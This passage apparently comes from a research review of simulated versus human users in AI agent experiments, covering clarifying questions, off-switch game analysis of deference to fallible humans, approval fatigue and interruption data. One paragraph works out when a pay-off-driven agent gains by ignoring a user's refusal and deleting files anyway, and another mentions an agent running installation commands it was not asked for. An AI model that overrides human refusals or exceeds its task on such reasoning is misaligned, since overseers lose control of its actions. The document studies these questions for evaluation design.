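where *P*(*g*) is the probability that the other person has goal *g*. Ask2Decide's measure leaves out the probabilities. If an agent thought the 10:00 deadline had only a 10% chance of being real, ignoring it would have an expected loss of 0.1 and playing safe 0.318, so finding out would be worth 0.1, well below 0.353. Tang and colleagues avoid having to invent probabilities, at the price of treating a remote possibility like a likely one.

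The solver also has an advantage over the agent because it knows the true deadlines. Before asking, the agent cannot tell whether vehicle 2 is due back at a harmless 10:40 or an awkward 9:30, so asking about both vehicles may be sensible even if one of the questions turns up a twin. The twins therefore probably make agents' judgement look somewhat worse than it is.

### Replies to a wrong plan

Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They were not professional dispatchers, so the experimenters gave them the notes, a check on whether each plan would work, and an optional helper that pointed to the relevant note. The same agent also ran three times per task with a default simulator, which was a language model given the notes and the answering rule in a single prompt.

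| | People | Default simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24.2 | 35.1 |
| Notes disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Left out the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% |

People wrote less than the simulators but disclosed slightly more. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o front-loaded details in τ-bench, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users revealed more than real ones in its chats. The answering rule probably accounts for this contrast, because it stops a simulator from volunteering everything in its first message. The large difference came after the agent made a mistake, when people often said only that the plan was wrong or gave a hint, while the default simulator nearly always stated the fact that would fix it.

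The agent's plans failed at different stages with the two kinds of user:

| Plans that could not be carried out | First plan | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| People, facts available only by asking | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Default simulator, facts available only by asking | 48.5% | 6.1% |
| People, all facts given at the start | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Default simulator, all facts given at the start | 3.0% | 0.0% |

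The default simulator was harder to plan for at first and easier later. Before the first plan, a simulator that answers only the question gives the agent just what it asked for, whereas a person may also mention the next item on the list. This is a guess, though it would fit the slightly higher number of notes in people's replies. After a wrong plan, the simulator's rejection includes the correction. The agent can then run its solver again with the new fact, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, instead of having to find out why the plan won't work.

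The number of unusable plans fell by about seven eighths between the first and final plans with the default simulator, and by about three quarters with people. The two kinds of user look much the same if only the final plans are compared. Those were unusable in 6 of 79 sessions with people and 4 of 66 with the simulator, a difference that could easily be chance. The first plans were unusable in 26 of the 79 sessions with people and 32 of the 66 with the simulator. Even that gap is only borderline significant if all the sessions are independent, and they aren't quite, since each person took part in about four.

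A bare rejection still has some value. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult questions and had two models fix them with different amounts of feedback.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Qwen3-8B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
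| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model gained about a third as much from learning that there was an error as from the full correction. A capable model can find most planted errors by itself, as the first row shows, but checking won't reveal a deadline that only the user knows. A bare rejection should therefore help less in a planning task, unless the agent responds by asking another question.

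Real chat logs offer a rough check on the 43%. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one of the researchers read 223 conversations between people and chatbots and found 31 messages telling the model it was wrong. Thirteen of them, or 42%, gave no further information. The close match is partly luck, since a sample of 31 messages is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 60%. The chatbots are also now old, but the users had not been given notes or told which questions to answer.

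Some simulated users add explanations that real users would not give. According to Huang, when the assistant challenged something the user had said, GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, replied in 21.2% of cases that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% for real users. In a sample of 40 such replies, about half reinterpreted the request, often by adding something the user had never mentioned. Giving the simulated user a written goal would probably make invented explanations rarer, but in a deference experiment they would be worse than a plain "no" because the agent would act on them.

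### A simulator built from the sessions

Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build CalOp, a calibrated operator. They did not fine-tune a model. CalOp produces each reply in three steps:

1. Ordinary code draws the type of reply at random, using rates from the human sessions. It settles whether to accept the plan, reject it, hint at the problem or correct it, and sets a target length and a maximum number of facts.
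2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message literally asks about. If the agent names an object whose details have changed, the reply must state the change, with exact numbers. A rejection must concern a note that the plan violates.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply at the target length, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

Separating the first step from the third seems wise. When Huang showed Luna real users' replies to imitate, Luna's overall objection rate moved closer to theirs, but Luna still did not object at the same moments as they did. CalOp sets the frequency of bare rejections in code and uses the examples only for wording.

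To see whether CalOp answers like a person, the researchers gave it the conversation leading up to each of the 321 human replies and had it write its own. They compared the results on 11 measures, such as length, repetition and the number of notes disclosed:

*D* = (1 ÷ 11) × Σ |*a* − *h*| ÷ max(|*h*|, 0.05)

where *a* is the simulator's average on a measure and *h* the human one. The default simulator scored 0.395 and CalOp 0.213. CalOp left out the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans, close to the human 43%.

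This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because more than half of it comes from reply length and the left-out facts, which the designers set from the human data in the first step. About half of the 321 replies came from the nine participants whose behaviour supplied the rates. CalOp was also the best of several versions scored in the same way, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new people.

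CalOp gave a wrong or invented answer 1.1% of the time. A script that asked about every note in turn reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. It failed on the other one because CalOp mentioned a football match without saying that the person therefore couldn't attend. Tang and colleagues give no error rate for their human participants, but CalOp is probably more reliable than a person, because people in other experiments made more mistakes than it did. In the Battleship study by Grand and colleagues, people who only had to answer yes or no were right 92.5% of the time. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), 12 to 17% of users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for.

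CalOp may also be less consistent than a person in how much it explains. It has no profile of an individual user, so it can explain one rejection fully and not explain the next, whereas some people are presumably terse throughout. An agent that learned to recognise terse users and question them more closely would therefore benefit little from that skill when tested with CalOp.

The researchers also compared the agent's final plans on the 22 tasks:

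| | People | Default simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Plan that could be carried out | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| Average loss | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

CalOp is closer to people in two rows and the default simulator is closer in one. The uncertainty is much larger than any of these differences (the 95% interval for the loss with people runs from 0.047 to 0.201), so the comparison doesn't show which simulator is closer overall. It also leaves out the first plans, where the default simulator had differed most from people.

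### Results with CalOp in place of the default simulator

Tang and colleagues then ran the same agent once with each simulator on the 24 smaller tasks, which seem to be the 22 from the human study and two more.

| | Default simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| First plans that could not be carried out | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Final plans that could not be carried out | 3 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
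| Best possible final plans | 17 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.136 | 0.167 |

With CalOp, the agent found the best plan more often but also had a higher average loss. Every final plan was either perfect or unusable, and the four unusable ones had a loss of 1 each. With one run per task, differences this small mean little. Their small size is still surprising, because one simulator leaves out the correcting fact about seven times as often as the other. The agent could apparently make up for a bare rejection by asking again or trying another plan, and it had two revisions to do so.

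The results for first plans are more worrying for CalOp. First plans failed less often with people than with the default simulator, but with CalOp they failed, if anything, more often. The CalOp comparison came from a different set of runs with a different solver, so it is not strong evidence against CalOp. But there is no sign that calibration fixed the early part of the conversation, which matters for any benchmark that scores first plans.

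The main finding was that agents can plan well enough on tasks of this size but often fail to find out what they need to know. This does not seem to depend on whether a person or a simulator plays the user. When the user supplied all the facts at the start, only one or two of the 24 first plans were unusable with either simulator. The sessions with people had shown the same contrast, with 6.3% of first plans unusable when the user supplied all the facts at the start and 32.9% when the user did not.

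With CalOp as the user, Tang and colleagues tested four agents on all 43 tasks. Loss runs from 0 (best) to 1:

| | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Facts that matter learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
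| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

Before making their first plans, the agents learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than they learned the twins. On the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions, 11.2 on average, and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were clearly better than those of Gemini and DeepSeek, but the three agents' final plans were almost equally good. A ranking by final plans therefore depends heavily on how the user reacts to failure, which is also where the default simulator differs most from people. This weakens the argument that a shared simulated user treats all agents alike, because an agent that asks few questions relies more on what the user says after its first plan. But Tang and colleagues switched simulators for only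 one agent, so they cannot say whether a different simulator would change the ranking.

### How much weight the 43% can bear

The rate for real dispatchers could be higher or lower than 43%. The participants could see the missing facts and had a check that showed when a plan was wrong. A real dispatcher might forget the driver's deadline, or not notice that the plan misses it, and would then say even less. But a dispatcher whose driver is about to be late has more reason to explain the problem than a participant with nothing at stake.

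The experimenters had told people to answer only questions about a particular object, and some may have thought that volunteering the correction would break this rule. The default simulator had the same rule and stated the fact anyway, so part of the difference between people and the simulator may come from some people interpreting the rule more strictly. The chat logs count against this explanation, but 31 messages are too few to rule it out.

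The sample is also small. The 43% covers only replies that followed a wrong plan, and a few habitually curt people among the 19 could shift it considerably. A language model judged what the replies contained. Tang and colleagues describe the study as ongoing and say they will update it. For now, it is fairly good evidence that a default simulator explains its objections too readily, but weak evidence about how much that changes an agent's results.

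A more decisive experiment would assign the same tasks at random to CalOp, the default simulator and people who had no part in the calibration. Detecting a gap as large as that between 32.9% and 48.5% would take about 150 sessions per group, and more if each person did several. Half of the people should be free to volunteer whatever they like. If they then explained most of their rejections, the 43% would mainly reflect the answering rule. The experiment should also include at least two agents, one that asks a lot before planning and one that relies on corrections, because simulated users are useful for comparing agents only if they rank them in the same order as people do.

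## How noise and inconsistency change the value of deferring

A user may answer the agent's question wrongly because she misremembers which dentist she saw last time, or approve a booking without reading it. In most tests of agents, such mistakes only make the task harder and lower every agent's score a little. In a deference experiment, they also change whether the agent should have deferred. Checking an uncertain step makes sense if the user is careful, but not if she answers at random. If a simulated user is much more reliable than people are, the experiment will reward agents for asking questions that would waste time with real people.

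### The off-switch game with a fallible person

*The Off-Switch Game* gives the standard analysis. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Acting at once yields *U* and doing nothing yields 0. If the robot defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Write π(*U*) for the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

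Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could have either sign. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone even if it is fairly confident in its plan.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that looks like old backups. Deleting it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops every bad deletion. If she gives the wrong verdict at rate *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad, deferring is worth

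6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is better than acting if *e* is below 0.4, but not otherwise. If the user decides by tossing a coin, the value of deferring falls to 1, and the agent would do better to leave her alone.

The same threshold determines whether an agent that cares only about the pay-off should obey a refusal. When the user refuses, she has either wrongly blocked a good deletion (probability 0.6*e*) or rightly blocked a bad one (probability 0.4 × (1 − *e*)). Above *e* = 0.4, wrong refusals are more common than right ones, so the agent expects to gain by deleting anyway. An agent that overestimates its user's error rate therefore has a reason to override her, which is a more serious fault than asking too few questions.

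A single error rate also combines two kinds of error that affect the value of deferring differently. Let *p* be the share of good actions that the user blocks and *q* the share of bad ones that she lets through. Deferring then gains 4(1 − *q*) − 6*p* over acting. A user who approves everything has *q* = 1 and *p* = 0, so the gain is 0 and the agent would do equally well by acting without asking her.

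*The Off-Switch Game* models human error with a formula in which people are wrong mostly when little is at stake:

π(*U*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U* ÷ β))

A larger β means a less rational human. With β at 10, she chooses wrongly about 48% of the time when the stakes are 1 point either way, 27% when they are 10 and 5% when they are 30. If the agent's odds of being right are 6 to 4 in each case, it should consult her about the two larger decisions and make the smallest one itself. A self-driving car carrying only a toddler is an extreme case. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

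If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second part is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to *U*, such as lightning, triggered the switch. Any gain from deferring comes from the slope. If the human's verdicts are unrelated to what she wants, the slope is 0 and deferring can only make the robot worse off. This is also the case when a simulated user has lost track of its hidden goal.

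The value of deferring also depends on the agent's own uncertainty. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an agent with no uncertainty about a fallible human's preferences never does best by deferring. In the supporting simulation, agents faced 1,000 invented decision problems and learned from 30 noisy preferences in each. Agents that kept a range of possible preferences sometimes deferred, but those that kept only their single best estimate never did. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent too unsure of what people want will defer so often that it is of little use to them.

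### What an omission costs

A reply that leaves out the needed fact does less damage than a wrong one, because the agent can fall back on its own guess. If the user omits the fact with probability *w* and never says anything false, asking is worth 6(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, which is 4(1 − *w*) more than acting. In the example, an error therefore reduces the value of asking two and a half times as much as an omission does.

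In the planning sessions run by Tang and colleagues, the default simulator left out the correcting fact after 7% of wrong plans, and people left it out after 43%. The expected gain from asking is 3.72 at the simulator's rate and 2.28 at the human rate. If each question carries a penalty of 3, asking the simulated user gains 0.72 on net and asking the person loses 0.72, so the agent should question only the simulated user. Repeating the question does not help if each reply is equally likely to omit the fact, since the expected gain and the penalty stay the same.

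This example only illustrates how a reversal could happen, because the pay-offs and the penalty for asking a question are invented, and the 7% and 43% come from replies to wrong plans, not from answers to questions. The best policy differs between the two users only if the penalty is between 2.28 and 3.72. If it is close to zero, the agent should ask both users, and the simulator's extra helpfulness doesn't change the decision.

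The burden of asking a person is hard to measure. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides it into the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task. In the paper's model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. If she is available in a quarter of the periods, a lone question waits four periods on average. An agent with other work to do can ask earlier, since it loses less by waiting. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so following it would lead agents to ask too many questions of a person who makes mistakes.

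Penalising questions can also undermine the reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows that when messages carry a penalty, deferring is never the best choice for an agent that is certain of the human's preferences, even if the human is perfectly rational. It concludes that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages. Experiments that deduct points for every question are in tension with this advice, although they have a good reason for the deductions, since people do find questions tiresome.

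### Four things called noise

Researchers who make a simulated user "noisy" may have any of four things in mind, and an agent should respond to each differently.

Random error is a slip that the same person might not repeat, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading a date. Asking again helps because the errors tend to cancel out. If the user in the folder example is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 10.4% of the time, which raises the value of deferring from 4 to 4.96. The two extra questions are worth asking only if each one reduces that value by less than 0.48.

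A simulated user drifts when its early replies fit the hidden goal but its later ones fit something else. Asking again may then just produce the same wrong answer. People also change their minds, but then the goal itself has changed and the agent should follow. When a simulated user drifts, the judge still scores the agent against the original goal.

Variety between people means that each user is fairly consistent but users differ. If half of them never make a mistake and the other half are wrong 60% of the time, the average error rate is 30%, and an agent that defers to everyone gets a payoff of 3. An agent that learns which users are reliable can defer to them and act alone for the rest, which raises its payoff to 4. If every simulated user is instead wrong 30% of the time, learning about individual users gives the agent no advantage.

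Systematic bias is an error that most people make in the same direction, such as approving whatever appears on the screen. Repeating a question any number of times will not remove this bias.

Experimenters can easily add noise to a simulated user's replies in two ways. They can raise the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next word, or they can have a script sometimes reply "I don't know" in place of the model.

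| | Does asking again help? | Higher temperature | Scripted "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Yes | Imitates it partly, more in wording than in decisions | Imitates omissions but not wrong answers |
| Drift | Rarely | May cause some by accident | Does not imitate it |
| Variety between people | Only with users whose errors are random | Does not imitate it, because every reply is a fresh draw | Imitates differences in willingness to answer, if each simulated person has a fixed rate |
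| Systematic bias | No | Does not imitate it | Does not imitate it |

Raising a model's temperature simulates even random error less well than it appears to, because a model that assigns a very high probability to the user saying yes will mostly produce yes in different words. Scripted brush-offs like those in the REVOIR experiment test only for omissions. Using several simulators adds some variety but does not remove a bias that they share, and an experimenter has to measure a bias in people before imitating it.

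### Simulated users that lose the goal

Drift is common enough in simulated users to affect results. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read about 50 conversations in which small open models played the user, and sorted the departures from the goal:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Mixes up or forgets parts of the goal | 33% |
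| Contradicts the goal or the facts it came with | 23% |
| Ends too early or never ends | 21% |
| Runs out of turns before covering everything | 12% |
| Fixes on one part of the goal and neglects the rest | 11% |

One simulated user had instructions to return one item and exchange another, but asked to return both. Another was meant to have no credit card details to hand, but invented some when the booking required them. Mix-ups and contradictions make up 56% of the failures. They are like the errors measured by the error rate *e*, because the agent gets a definite but false reply. In most of the other failures, the user leaves something unsaid, which is closer to the omissions measured by the omission rate *w*.

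To measure the problem on a larger scale, the researchers split each goal into parts and had a language model update the status of every part after each turn. General-purpose models with 7 to 72 billion parameters failed on roughly 10 to 40% of the parts, depending on the model and the test. Failure rates also varied widely by type of part. On τ-bench's shop tasks, the simulated users achieved or properly attempted at least 96% of their main objectives but followed only 37 to 46% of the rules about how to behave, such as being private and revealing little. So a simulated user may well ask for the right refund while ignoring the instruction that was supposed to make it hard to question.

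The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A single slip in ten turns counts as breaking a rule of behaviour for the whole conversation, while an objective counts as met if the simulated user made a fair attempt at it. Human annotators also agreed with the scoring model less often on these rules (72.7%) than on any other kind of goal. Even after a generous correction, simulated users would still follow the rules much less often than they meet the objectives.

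Reminding the simulator of its progress before every reply raised the average by up to 5.4 percentage points. Further training on such reminders, and then on rewards for keeping to the goal, raised it by up to 14.1 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from keeping 41% of the behavioural rules to 62% on the airline tasks, and from 37% to 47% on the shop tasks. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger ones probably drift less, but this needs checking.

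*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains an agent called CIGAsk to ask for clarification when a question about company accounts is ambiguous. Each time the agent asks the simulated user something, its reward depends on how much the reply raises the probability that another model assigns to the correct answer. That model is frozen, so the reward standard stays the same as the agent learns. A false reply lowers the probability, so the agent can lose reward for asking a good question.

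The main simulator was GPT-4o. Li and colleagues replaced it with two smaller models, gave them the same hidden intent, and compared the resulting agents:

| Simulated user | Agent asked when the query was ambiguous | Accuracy overall (F1) | Accuracy after asking (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85.6% | 0.783 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.2% | 0.677 | 0.536 |

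They then read the replies in eight ambiguous cases. The 7-billion-parameter model's replies matched the hidden intent in all eight, and the 3-billion-parameter model's in one. For example, when asked which expense was meant, the smaller model answered research and development, but the hidden intent was selling and administrative costs. Although eight cases are few, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The results are compatible with a true rate of at least 63% for the larger model and at most 53% for the smaller one.

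With the unreliable simulator, the agent learned to ask about half as often, as the off-switch game would predict. The agent could not tell that its user's mistakes came from a weak model rather than from the kind of person it would later serve. If the small simulator also answered during the final test, its false replies would explain part of the loss of accuracy, but less of the fall in asking, because the agent decides whether to ask before it sees the first reply. Li and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested the agent with noisy or human replies.

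### How often people approve

Drift makes simulated users less reliable than their designers intend, but for approvals the greater danger seems to be that they are too reliable.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. That rate is weak evidence about errors, since most commands are harmless and a perfect judge might approve even more. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

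With the pay-offs from the folder example, deferring to a user who catches 13.6% of bad actions and never blocks a good one is worth only 0.54 more than acting. After 50 requests, the gain is down to 0.20. If she also blocks 3% of good actions, which is the overall refusal rate among real users, the gain falls to 0.02.

These results also conflict with the assumption that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Users who have approved dozens of routine commands probably stop reading, so their care depends on what they expect the next request to be rather than on what it is. But the testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth request, because people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result,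 because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

That check, a model that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. The check is designed to catch danger, not to behave like a person, so it is not a simulated user. But a simulated user that compares every request with a written goal is more like the check than like a tired tester. If such a user caught bad actions at the same rate as the check and never blocked a good one, deferring would gain 3.56 in the folder example, more than six times the gain with the testers.

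Users of the same coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. They scrutinise a plan much more closely than one in a long series of commands, so an experiment that gives its simulated user a single level of strictness will get at least one of these rejection rates wrong. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

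Approval of finished work changes similarly over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025.

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

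The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, since reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved instead. They found that reviewers approved less human code over the same months, which rules out general leniency but not better code from the agents. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, although experience and date increase together for any one reviewer.

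The reviewers differed widely. Over the whole period, 52 of the 400 never approved anything and 5 approved everything. About half became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. A simulated reviewer would therefore need to match more than the average approval rate.

### How often people step in

Interrupting an agent partly replaces approving its steps in advance. In February 2026, The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study of its coding agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions and interrupted about 5% of its steps. Among users with about 750 sessions of experience, those figures were over 40% and about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain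 trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks. People who approve fewer steps may therefore still be paying attention.

An agent does not always learn what the user wants from being interrupted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The agent learned that it had gone wrong but got no new information about the goal.

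Other interruptions concern the agent's competence. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people stepped in because the agent had made a mistake, kept repeating steps without progress, had misjudged a preference, or could not handle a difficult page. Some stopped it before a step they could not undo, especially if an earlier error had already forced them to repeat the task. Participants also differed in how much they intervened, from taking over the work to leaving the agent alone. An agent that treats every stop as evidence about preferences would draw the wrong conclusion when a user stepped in only to get past a drop-down menu.

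Simulated users also usually can't interrupt an agent the way a person can by pressing stop while it is still working. They produce a message only when the software gives them a turn, normally after the agent has finished speaking. If the software instead pauses after every step to ask the simulated user whether to stop, the experiment tests approval rather than interruption, and people handle the two quite differently.

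### The missing comparison

No experiment seems to have given people and simulated users the same requests for approval, or the same chances to stop an agent, and compared their decisions, though one may exist because research in this area is growing quickly. The closest studies are only partial substitutes. The pilot by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues covered only verdicts on finished conversations, and Anthropic compared people with a safety check rather than with simulated users. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), GPT-5.5 marked the points in coding agents' work where somebody should redirect or pause the agent, and human auditors rejected 25.3% of them. The model apparently often flagged points where people saw no need to step in, but the figure does not show how often it missed problems.

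A direct test could use recorded agent runs with written goals. People and simulated users would see the same requests, a few of which would conflict with the goal. The experimenters would place these bad requests both early and late in a session, and count blocked good actions and approved bad ones separately. To tell a fall from 17% to 5% apart from chance, they would need about 100 people at each stage, with one bad request each. Participants should lose part of their pay if a bad action goes through, so they have a reason to read the requests.

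The experiment should repeat some requests in a second session a week later. If a participant misjudges a request the first time but changes her verdict the second time, the mistake was probably random error. If she repeats the mistake, it is a habit, and if most participants make the same mistake, it is a bias that the simulated user should share. To test interruptions, participants would have a stop button while they watch the agent work, and the simulated user would need to run alongside the agent instead of waiting for its turn.

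The simulated user is good enough for deciding whether the agent should defer if its error rates lead to the same decision as people's, even if it is far more careful than any person. The experimenters could check this by working out the decision for each kind of user from the measured error rates and a realistic penalty for each request.

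## Whether an experiment's conclusions hold when people replace the simulator

An experiment with simulated users can support three kinds of conclusion. A level is a figure for one agent, such as a success rate of 70%. A ranking orders agents, for example by placing agent A above agent B for deferring at the right moments. A direction is whether a change raises or lowers an outcome, for example that withholding information from an agent lowers its success. If the simulator behaves differently from people, some of these conclusions are more likely to be wrong than others.

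Suppose a simulator raises agent A's success rate by *b*A points over what it would be with people, and agent B's by *b*B. A's measured success rate is then wrong by *b*A, but the measured gap between the agents is wrong only by *b*A − *b*B, which is zero if the simulator raises both rates equally. The ranking reverses only if this difference favours the worse agent and exceeds the true gap. The same arithmetic applies to the direction of an effect, with two versions of the experiment in place of two agents.

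The biases may not cancel if the agents rely on different habits of the user. Suppose agent A asks for a missing fact and then acts once, while agent B guesses and counts on the user to correct it. A guess is right half the time. People and simulated users both answer A's question 80% of the time, and otherwise A guesses, so it succeeds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of tasks. After a wrong guess, B succeeds only if the user's objection contains the fact. In the planning sessions run by Tang and colleagues, the default simulator left the fact out 7% of the time and people 43%. With those rates, the results are:

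| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, asks first | 90% | 90% |
| Agent B, guesses first | 96.5% | 78.5% |
| Either agent, with the fact from the start | 100% | 100% |

B beats A by 6.5 points with simulated users but loses by 11.5 with people, because the simulator gets A's level exactly right and overstates B's by 18 points. The direction of the fact's effect still holds, since withholding the fact hurts both agents with both kinds of user. Other directions can reverse. In the earlier example of the agent deleting a folder, a question with a penalty of 3 was worth asking with one kind of user but not with the other.

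### Lost in Simulation

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a level. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the customer. On all 115 tasks, with three runs for each simulator, the agent's success rate was:

| Simulated customer | Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
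| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap of almost 9 points between the two Claude models is probably real, though it is the largest of six comparisons and is based on few runs. Seshadri and colleagues cannot tell whether Sonnet 4.5 made the tasks easier because it is more capable or because it had seen τ-bench in training. Either way, anyone who compares published scores without checking which model played the customer could mistake an easier customer for a better agent.

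The researchers then recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose the tasks by running each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then taking three tasks at each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks, two harder and two easier. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions and asked participants to talk as they normally would.

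| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Seshadri and colleagues calculated the calibration error across six levels of difficulty, using the same measure as Zhou and colleagues' own τ-bench study. With American participants, the error was largest at two levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator in three runs out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate ones look easier.

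### How much of the error is chance

With people as customers, the agent scored 45.2% on the 18 tasks, only 4.8 points below its average with the GPT-4o simulator, which is 50% on these tasks by design. Its 67.8% with GPT-4o is not comparable because it covers all 115 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues also ran four more batches of simulations on the 18 tasks with small changes to the simulator's prompt, and got 46.7%, 47.8%, 51.1% and 55.6%. The score with people is below all four, but only 1.5 points below the lowest.

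The calibration error has a more serious problem, because five runs are too few to establish how difficult a task is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 10%, it will still score 0 out of 5 about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The task then goes into the 0% group, and any new set of users, simulated or human, will appear to do better than expected. Likewise, new users will appear to do worse than expected on tasks that happened to score 5 out of 5.

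Some calibration error would be expected even if people were exactly as easy to serve as the simulator. As a rough estimate, if the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks that scored 0 out of 5 have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks that scored 5 out of 5 have an average of 86%. This shift toward the middle alone produces a calibration error of 8.6 points. With only three tasks at each level and a limited number of conversations, the expected error rises to about 11 points, or about 9 if more of the tasks have true rates near 0 or 100%.

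Most of the 15.1 points could arise without any difference between people and the simulator, and the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English are about what chance would produce. Drift would also make the hardest tasks look easier with people, though not by as much as 30.8 points. The low success on the moderate tasks is better evidence of a real difference because drift would not produce it, but that result depends on three tasks.

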